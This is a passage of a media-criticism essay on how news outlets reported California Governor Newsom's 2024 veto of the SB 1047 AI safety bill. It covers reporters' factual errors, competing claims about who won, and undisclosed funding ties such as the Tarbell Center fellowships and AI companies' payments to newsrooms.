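| Axios | Big Tech won, or small entrepreneurs and academia did | An advocacy group; Nancy Pelosi | Ignores use |
| Bloomberg, in West Hawaii Today | Nobody | – | Ignores use; lacks evidence |
| Fortune, by Brice | Nobody | – | Too broad; ignores use |

Unlike the other articles, Politico's didn't report any of the objections in Newsom's veto message. White and Korte gave other people's explanations for the veto, covering the lobbying, the donors, Pelosi's intervention and Newsom's possible run for president. They also quoted his earlier remarks about keeping California competitive.

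### "A major blow" and "another win"

The Associated Press first reported the veto in a one-sentence alert that named no winner. A New Mexico television station still carries the alert, *California governor vetoes bill that would have set first-in-the-nation AI safety measures* (2024). The second paragraph of the full report called the veto "a major blow" to efforts to rein in the industry. Near the end, the reporter called it "another win in California for big tech companies and AI developers", many of which had spent the past year lobbying. The reporter attributed the surrounding sentences to supporters, critics or Newsom, but not these two, so readers would have taken them as fact.

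The Associated Press's phrase "a major blow" is defensible, since the veto ended the most ambitious AI bill of the year and Wiener himself called it a setback. The Associated Press also called the veto "another win," pointing to two other bills that had died in August, one on labeling AI-generated content and one on discrimination in hiring. But Newsom had already signed SB 942, which requires developers of generative AI to build information about a file's origin into the content their systems produce. A reader of the Associated Press report could easily have concluded that the industry had escaped labeling rules altogether. CalMatters, in a report that CALÓ News republished, did mention that Newsom had signed a law to help people tell whether AI had made something.

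ABC News ran both sentences, as did CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill* and KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. The "major blow" passage also opened the Associated Press' *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024) on Broadband Breakfast, a telecommunications news site, and appeared in India in The Hindu's *California governor Gavin Newsom vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. Someone who searched for news of the veto that week might have mistaken one newsroom's judgment about who won for the independent judgment of several.

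The copies also differed in ways that mattered:

- CBS left out Wiener's statement, so its readers got the reporter's verdict but no reaction from the bill's author. KQED left it out too but added its own interview with him.
- ABC's copy described the threshold as a high level of computing power *and* more than $100 million, and then reported that no current model had reached it, which was probably true. The CBS and KQED copies gave only the cost. That made the next sentence doubtful, since Google's Gemini Ultra had probably cost more than that.
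- ABC and KQED ended with a disclosure that the Associated Press had a licensing agreement with OpenAI, one of the bill's opponents. The CBS copy stopped several paragraphs earlier and didn't include it.

KQED's copy is marked as updated at 4:30 p.m., so the Associated Press may have added the computing threshold later that day. If so, the copies on CBS and KQED were never corrected.

KQED also published its own article, *California Blinks*, in which no reporter declares a winner. Its account of the veto is quite different from the other one on KQED's site. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested in the article that people in Sacramento couldn't predict the bill's effects and, given so many warnings from industry, might have seen a veto as the safer choice.

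### Newsom's reasons in other people's words

Several reporters replaced Newsom's unusual argument with the familiar one about innovation. NPR reported that Newsom had found the bill's "stringent" rules onerous for the state's leading AI companies. Michigan Public's version, under the same headline, said the rules could burden those companies while Silicon Valley competed in a global AI race. In his veto message, Newsom had used "stringent" to object to regulating basic functions, and he did not mention a global race. The Associated Press similarly reported him as saying that rigid requirements could have hurt the industry. He had said something close to that at a technology conference earlier in the month, when he warned of a "chilling effect", but it was not his main argument on the day of the veto.

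Fortune reported that Newsom found the bill "too broad", which was only half of his complaint. He thought it was too broad in what it required of large models and too narrow because it left out small ones. Brice also reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus only on high-risk uses. Newsom criticized SB 1047 for ignoring those uses, but he didn't propose limiting the next bill to them.

CalMatters gave the fullest short account. In three paragraphs it covered innovation, low-risk uses, the lack of research and the danger of cheaper models, and quoted Newsom's view that California might well need to act alone. The Wall Street Journal was also accurate, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. The Journal used examples to explain the point about use: a small model might handle medical records or an electrical grid, while a large one handled customer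 service.

Courthouse News and Bloomberg reported that Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a disaster before acting. The Associated Press, NPR and the Los Angeles Times left this out, though the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times mentioned his plan to develop other safeguards. The omission was significant because Newsom had accepted the bill's central premise and rejected its method.

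### What the bill would have done

The bill's text had not changed for a month by the day of the veto, but reporters still described it in conflicting ways. Their most important mistakes were about liability.

NPR wrote that the bill would have made technology companies "legally liable for harms caused by AI models". The public radio station WFDD posted a summary that described the liability even more broadly, as covering harms caused by AI. The California Legislature's final text made companies liable only for violating the bill, so a company that had taken reasonable care and followed the other rules would not have owed damages under the bill, even after a catastrophe. The bill also would not have made a company liable because its chatbot gave someone bad medical advice or libeled someone.

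Jacobin's opinion article did better on this point than NPR's news report. It explained that a company could be liable if its model caused a disaster and its safeguards also fell short of industry practice or government standards. This simplified the bill, which made other developers' practices only one factor for a court to weigh, but it told readers that liability depended on fault. Bloomberg's early version was better still. It gave the "reasonable care" standard and the $500 million figure for damage, and explained that the attorney general could sue companies that didn't comply. But it wrongly reported that outsiders would test companies' models. The bill called for outside auditors to check companies' compliance.

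The Los Angeles Times repeated its mistake from the week before, reporting that the state could hold developers liable for harm from models "they directly control". KQED's own article used the same sentence almost word for word. Readers of either article would have missed why companies such as Meta worried about models they had published.

Newsom may have been the source of another error in the coverage. He described the Board of Frontier Models as a state body that would "oversee the development of these models". The board would have approved regulations, but it would have had no power to supervise a company's work. Roll Call and ThePrint, which carried a Reuters story, both reported that the board would have the broader oversight role.

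Reports made fewer mistakes about the cost thresholds. The Verge's report, which also circulated as The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, gave both correctly. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* incorrectly said that the bill applied to models costing $100 million "to use", when the threshold was based on the cost of training.

NPR gave no figure for the threshold and described the covered models only as "massively powerful". It reported the opponents' argument that the bill would stifle the growth of "early-stage companies", which counts as unchecked repetition of the startup claim by the test applied to the other reports. The Associated Press gave the threshold but repeated the critics' warning about open-source software without comparing it with the bill's text.

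Loose reporting also helped the bill's supporters. CalMatters wrote that 59 percent of California voters supported the bill, "according to one poll", and Fortune cited support from nearly 80 percent of voters nationally. Neither mentioned that groups favoring the bill had commissioned those polls.

### What each side said

Most outlets quoted the statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, usually for its line about a "setback" for oversight of massive corporations. His answer to Newsom's reasoning got less attention. Wiener complained that the governor faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also wrote that he would have welcomed this input while the bill could still be changed, and told KQED that the governor's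 office had not engaged with his during the legislative process. If so, the objection about smaller models looks like a late addition.

Among the sponsors, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble" with public safety, while Olle blamed the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry". In Axios, the nonprofit Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Gary Marcus, who had defended the bill against Li in August, told KQED that amendments had already weakened it and that its value was mostly symbolic.

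Among the bill's opponents, Google thanked Newsom for helping California lead in "responsible AI tools". OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the state on "well-defined areas" such as deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, none of which has much to do with catastrophic harm. In a post quoted by Roll Call, the investor Marc Andreessen thanked the governor for choosing economic growth and "freedom to compute" over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". But Newsom had just written that safety rules were necessary.

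Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, told CalMatters that she was disappointed the bill hadn't dealt with civil rights or the workplace. But she liked its testing requirement and hoped the coalition behind it would help pass later laws.

### Was it a win for Big Tech?

Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted a veto and got one, so the Associated Press accurately described the result as a "win". But the same sentence mentioned the companies' lobbying, which suggests that lobbying produced the veto, and the evidence for that is circumstantial.

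The most useful account of the veto came a day later in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), which has a section headed "Siding with Big Tech". Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies from January through June. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. The newspaper also reported that he had announced his veto of a union-backed bill on driverless trucks the day before he vetoed SB 1047.

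The same article has evidence on the other side. Newsom had signed a law that year limiting "addictive feeds" for children, over the objections of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, two trade groups that had also opposed SB 1047. He may also have had reasons to protect the industry apart from any lobbying. The investor Kim-Mai Cutler pointed out to Politico that technology drives the biggest swings in California's income tax revenue, which any governor needs to balance the budget.

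"Big Tech" is the less accurate part of the phrase. Roll Call described the bill's opponents as an "eclectic mix" that included Mozilla and eight Democrats in Congress. Berkeley professors and startup founders had also signed the letter asking for a veto. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that his organization wanted AI regulation even though it had opposed this bill. Elon Musk and, more hesitantly, Anthropic had supported it. "A win for most of the tech industry" would have covered all of this.

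The largest developers gained most directly from the veto because they were the companies the bill was likely to cover. Pelosi thanked Newsom for enabling "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". But the bill would have placed no duties on most small companies and universities, so they gained from the veto only if the bill would have cut off their access to open models.

Jacobin went further than the evidence in presenting the veto as Big Tech beating democracy. The Legislature had passed the bill by wide margins, but a governor's veto is an ordinary part of lawmaking, and the Los Angeles Times noted that two-thirds of each house could have overridden it. The Senate's 30 votes for the final bill would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short.

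Newsom said he wanted rules for smaller models as well as large ones. If he meant it, he was promising the industry more regulation, and that is the strongest objection to calling the veto a win for the industry. Few of the bill's supporters believed him. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted, asked whether a single person in California thought this was the real reason for the veto. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had worried about a chilling effect only weeks earlier, and found it absurd that he would have signed a more comprehensive bill. Mowshowitz found only one person, Dean Ball, who took at least some of the governor's words as genuine. Ball had opposed SB 1047 and feared that rules for each use of AI would be worse.

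Later events support part of that suspicion. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025), it requires "the most advanced AI companies" to report their safety protocols and greatest risks. A law aimed at those companies is in tension with his warning about a false sense of security. It is more consistent with his demand for evidence, because the California Governor's Office (2025) credited the report he had commissioned after the veto. Reporters couldn't have known this in September 2024, but they could have asked his office whether he would have signed the same bill with a lower threshold. The Associated Press, NPR and Los Angeles Times reports don't mention that question.

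## After the veto: rival verdicts on the coverage

Critics of the SB 1047 coverage disagreed about which side it had helped. Supporters of the bill complained that investors' false claims had reached the public with too little challenge. Opponents complained that the press gave too much credit to predictions of catastrophe and too little attention to the effective-altruist money behind them. Neither side offered much evidence from news reports, and some of the critics had interests of their own. By late 2025, people were also arguing about who pays reporters to cover AI.

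### Claims "laundered" through better-known people

Lovely and Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, made the supporters' case in "Lies and deception", published September 17, 2024, in Transformer, which covers AI. They accused Andreessen Horowitz of starting false claims that were then "laundered through other, more reputable people" and cited as fact.

Their main example began with the firm's claim that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, which Fei-Fei Li repeated in Fortune. Members of Congress then made an error of their own in a letter to Newsom, saying the bill would make companies follow federal guidance that didn't exist yet. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered that the guidance did exist and that the bill didn't require anyone to follow it. Pelosi cited Li and the members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI's letter cited Pelosi and the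 same members.

This is a good account of how a weak claim gains prestige, but every step in it is a letter, a statement or an opinion article. To show that reporters were careless, Hashim and Lovely would have needed news articles that repeated the claims without checking them against the bill.

Such articles existed, including Tech Brew's on open source and NPR's on the veto, but CalMatters had explained the basis for the claim about jail. Hashim and Lovely were mainly attacking an investor's campaign and may have seen no need to review the news coverage, but without that review their article isn't enough to judge how well reporters handled the claims.

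They did offer one fact that reporters could have used. In November 2023, Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how AI models reach their answers, had been "resolved". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim. That record is a reason to check the firm's descriptions of technical bills more closely.

Hashim and Lovely also conceded there was a reasonable case against SB 1047 and named Timothy Lee and Dean Ball as critics who argued in good faith. But they trusted their own side too much. They quoted Wiener's assurance that the bill had "never required" developers to keep the ability to shut down modified models outside their control, although the February text could be read as requiring that.

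Some of the rebuttals reached a wide audience. In the list of articles published after the veto, Lovely noted that the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, Axios, Vox and Fortune had referred to this reporting and analysis.

Astral Codex Ten, another supporter of the bill, called the investors' campaign "dishonest" but doubted that it had decided the outcome. The blog considered Andreessen Horowitz only one of several major players, and perhaps not the one with the most political clout. It put more weight on donors with long ties to Newsom, such as Ron Conway. That fits Newsom's veto message, which mentioned none of the three claims about jail, open source and startups. If the blog is right, poor reporting of those claims may have misled the public without making much difference to the governor.

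### Who paid the supporters' critics

Hashim and Lovely criticized Li for not disclosing her investor, but their own article doesn't mention who was paying Hashim. In 2024 he was journalist in residence at the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds AI reporting and started Transformer. Tarbell's largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which had also given nearly $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill.

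Readers of an attack on one side's undisclosed interests would have wanted to know about this, and the article could have disclosed it in one sentence. It doesn't make the article wrong, just as Li's investor didn't make hers wrong.

Lovely's position is less clear. Lovely describes nearly three months of full-time reporting on the bill, but the list names no funder for it. The 11 articles listed include the news reports on the open letters, a profile of Wiener for TIME and the Jacobin opinion article about Big Tech beating democracy. A freelancer can write both news and opinion, but an editor who commissioned a news report from Lovely in September was hiring someone who had already accused the industry of dropping its mask over the bill.

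Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, named Lovely a reporter in residence, apparently after the veto. According to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, the firm announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic. If the appointment did follow the veto, it is weak evidence about the articles Lovely wrote before then, though it would be worth disclosing in later ones about Anthropic.

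### "AI panic"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made the opposite case at the end of the year in Techdirt's *2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone*. Weiss-Blatt argued that "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity, had become media stars in 2023 and used the attention to influence lawmakers. In this account, SB 1047 was a "cautionary tale" about what happens when politicians listen to them.

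Most of the evidence about the media comes from 2023. TIME published an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting down large training runs and being willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and doubted that humans would survive the century, appeared on CNN. Weiss-Blatt accused TIME of continuing a "full-blown love affair with AI doomers."

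These examples show that editors and producers gave a platform to people making alarming claims, but not how reporters treated SB 1047. To show that, Weiss-Blatt would have needed news articles that presented a catastrophe as likely or left critics out, and the review of the year names none. It illustrates the fight with a collage of headlines about how the bill would strangle innovation and open-source AI, which fit poorly with the claim that the press favored the bill's supporters.

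The 2024 coverage mostly doesn't fit Weiss-Blatt's complaint either. The Associated Press and Semafor both noted that the disasters the bill was meant to prevent were speculative, and Tech Brew didn't name any. TIME's report on the four professors comes closest to what she described, because it left out their admission of uncertainty.

Weiss-Blatt also suggested that media attention had led to the bill. The article mentions that Dan Hendrycks put the probability of doom at 80 percent, then continues, "Next thing you know, he collaborated with Senator Scott Wiener". CJR, citing the New York Times, described a more private origin, reporting that Wiener conceived of the bill after attending "salons" in San Francisco where researchers, entrepreneurs and philosophers discussed AI.

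The complaint about money is much stronger. Few news reports identified who funded the bill's sponsors, and the best account was in an opinion article by Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. Weiss-Blatt's own figure, $1.6 billion for effective altruism's spending on existential risk from AI, is too broad to help much. About two-fifths of it is a cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, which wasn't one of the bill's sponsors. The grants to the Center for AI Safety are a better guide to the money behind SB 1047.

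More usefully, Weiss-Blatt wrote, almost in passing, that the Center for AI Safety had once proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations. That limit is a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047 and would have banned Meta's Llama 2. When Hendrycks told reporters that the bill mostly turned existing practice into law, they could have asked whether his group still wanted the stricter rule. The group, a sponsor of the bill, might have changed its mind, or it might have accepted a modest bill because it couldn't get a strict one. The answer would have helped readers judge the open-source community's fears.

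The biography under the article lists Weiss-Blatt's book on technology journalism and public relations and the newsletter "AI Panic", but no funder. The newsletter gives Weiss-Blatt a professional stake in the idea that there is a panic. Lovely, who was writing a book about the race to build superintelligent machines, had a similar stake in the idea that the danger is real.

### A review that wasn't one

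CJR reviews press coverage, but its August 2024 newsletter summarized the arguments over the bill without judging how reporters had handled them. The newsletter also placed the bill in the wrong chamber of the legislature.

The secondhand account in CJR's newsletter also omitted the most important fact, the $100 million threshold for covered models. CJR relayed Jeremy Howard's warning that only a few large corporations could afford to comply, but described the covered models only as those "of a certain size and power". It correctly reported that lawmakers had removed the perjury penalty, and it mentioned the Center for AI Safety's ties to effective altruism.

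The best coverage came from other writers. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had asked whether to blame an AI or its user when the AI causes harm. Kelsey Piper of Vox had pointed out that carmakers are liable for faulty cars, while search engine companies aren't liable for what people do with the results. Readers could learn more about SB 1047 from that comparison than from another story about innovation against safety, because it addressed who should be responsible for harm.

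### How people retold the story

Some journalists came to agree with the bill's supporters after the veto. Lovely was pleasantly surprised by a Financial Times column in which John Foley warned that AI companies might regret resisting regulation as Wall Street had. Foley wrote that rules can be imposed on an industry before or after it breaks something, and that AI was taking the second route. Astral Codex Ten described socialist magazines' coverage of the fight as surprisingly fair, and quoted Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, who had once thought most claims about AI were hype.

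Michaël Trazzi's 30-minute documentary about the bill came out in May 2025, after about eight months of work. He had planned an hour-long film with prominent people from both sides. In *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, posted on Manifund, a site where donors fund such projects, he wrote that the film was delayed partly because he rushed a first cut for a November 2024 conference, couldn't reuse much of that work, and spent much of December looking for an editor.

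Trazzi started the story earlier than most newspapers did. In *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* (2025), he wrote that most people began paying attention between May and September 2024. But Wiener had been talking to people about AI safety as early as March 2023, and he published an "intent bill" that September to gather sponsors. Reporters who began with the bill's introduction in February 2024 missed the period when its sponsors came together, which might have been the best time to ask who they were.

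Trazzi also said Anthropic's letters were cautious because some employees who cared about safety wanted the company to support the bill, while Amazon, one of its main investors, had concerns. This is one filmmaker's account, but it helps explain a position that reporters had described as everything from support to opposition. Few of them had looked for a disagreement inside the company.

By 2025, SB 1047 was mostly a point of comparison for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. In a Semafor opinion column, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Albergotti (2025) called SB 53 a more modest step than the "more punitive" bill Newsom had vetoed. The comparison is fair, since SB 1047 carried penalties that could start at $10 million, while SB 53 mainly required companies to report on safety. But "punitive" is an incomplete description of SB 1047 because it leaves out the tests and safeguards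 that companies could have used to avoid the fines.

The column also framed the new fight like the old one. Albergotti began by asking whether technology's unintended consequences were worse than regulation's. OpenAI had warned lawmakers that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law that people in the technology industry often blame for California's housing shortage. Companies were now objecting to a milder bill because of what might follow it.

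### The Tarbell Center

The argument over effective-altruist money reached newsrooms in late 2025. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani 2025), published by Semafor, reported that OpenAI then complained to NBC that the Tarbell Center had paid the reporter. Tarbell's donors included the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in NBC's story. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the story.

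Tarbell runs a fellowship that places early-career reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, TIME and The Verge for about nine months and pays them a stipend. It also gives grants to established journalists. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) records $150,000 for those grants and includes lobbying over AI policy among the suggested topics. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists ACX Grants as a donor in 2024. ACX Grants is run by Astral Codex Ten, which published the supporters' account of the SB 1047 fight.

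Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the center never directs coverage and that fellows and their newsrooms have "total autonomy". People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company also said fellows worked under the newsrooms' own editors. Tani found that the fellows had produced scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view on the story they cover. Semafor itself had briefly taken on a fellow earlier that year but published none of the fellow's work.

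The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tried to show that the funding affected coverage. It reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common subjects. That isn't surprising for reporters on the AI beat, and the review didn't compare them with reporters who had no such funding. The reviewed articles included stories about deepfakes, cheating and data centers' energy use, which many journalists with no link to effective altruism also cover.

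The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* raised a better objection, pointing out that an organization can influence coverage by choosing which reporters and story ideas to fund, even if it edits nothing afterward. The article is hostile and also presents a much larger theory about donors and Democrats.

Tarbell's own recruiting supports this. The Tarbell Fellowship advertised for its 2024 fellows on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it described journalism as a career neglected by people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It said journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards", which is an advocate's reason for becoming a reporter. The center's website, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, says it judges applicants on their journalism and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". The advertisement makes that claim harder to accept,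 though it doesn't mean the fellows wrote as advocates.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI researcher whom several Tarbell journalists had approached for articles, thought they were better than their senior colleagues. On the center's fundraising page, he wrote that they had read the papers, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors. He was also recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. His praise is useful evidence about the quality of the work, but it also shows how small this world is, since a researcher whom reporters consulted was helping direct money to the program that paid them. (Tarbell returned all the donations from that page in September 2026, over an unrelated hiring decision at Manifund, the site that hosted it.)

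### Did grant-funded reporters cover SB 1047?

At least one did. Hashim co-wrote "Lies and deception" during his year as Tarbell's journalist in residence. Harry Booth probably did too. He shared the byline on TIME's August 7 report on the letter from four professors, and Tarbell's fundraising page cites him as an example of a fellow placed at the magazine. The page doesn't give the year, but according to Tarbell Fellowship material, three of the first five fellows went to TIME in 2023, and Tarbell also listed the magazine among its 2024 placements.

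The TIME report has no disclosure about Tarbell. If Booth was a Tarbell fellow that August, the magazine should have included one, because the bill's best-known sponsor shared a major donor with the center. The article mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had funded Li's startup, but not the bill's sponsors or their funding. Weiss-Blatt could reasonably cite this as an example.

The article would be a poor example of bad reporting, though, because it gave readers the facts they needed to check the claims about startups and shutdowns. Editors worried about donors' influence would have to explain why a probable grant recipient helped write one of the more accurate reports of the summer.

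Most of the coverage had no visible connection to Tarbell. The center had only seven fellows in 2024 according to the Washington Examiner, or eight according to *AI Journalist*, a personal page by Bye, one of the fellows. The five reporters who covered the bill most often, at the Associated Press, Bloomberg, TechCrunch, the Los Angeles Times and CalMatters, are not named on Tarbell's fundraising page, though its list of journalists is incomplete.

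On the same page, Tarbell argues for more funding by citing SB 1047 as a case where investigations can reveal the industry's influence on regulation. That influence was real and deserved investigation, as did the sponsors' lobbying, which Tarbell doesn't mention.

Some AI safety groups have since gone much further than paying for reporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described an eight-week fellowship in 2026 that required social media creators to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. Nobody has produced evidence that Tarbell sets its fellows such a quota.

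### Money from the other direction

AI companies also pay news organizations. In August 2024, while reporters were covering SB 1047, California, Google and news publishers were negotiating a deal to fund journalism and an "AI Innovation Accelerator", CJR noted in its newsletter. Google opposed the bill. There is no evidence that the talks affected anyone's reporting, but publishers had at least as much at stake in them as a newsroom has in one fellow's salary.

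OpenAI's payments have grown since then. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reported that the company was again backing a nonprofit that supports local newsrooms. In 2024 it had started a program of grants and AI credits for several metropolitan newspapers. Axios disclosed in the article that it has its own deal with OpenAI. By April 2026 OpenAI had also bought a technology talk show, TBPN, and promised to respect its "editorial independence", a phrase Tarbell also uses. The Nation (2026) treated OpenAI's promise with some scorn.

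A grant or licensing deal benefits a whole news organization, while a Tarbell fellowship pays the person writing the story. The fellowship is therefore a more direct influence on an article and a stronger case for a disclosure beside the byline. But OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, so newsrooms that covered the bill also needed to disclose its payments to them, as the Associated Press did at the end of its veto report.
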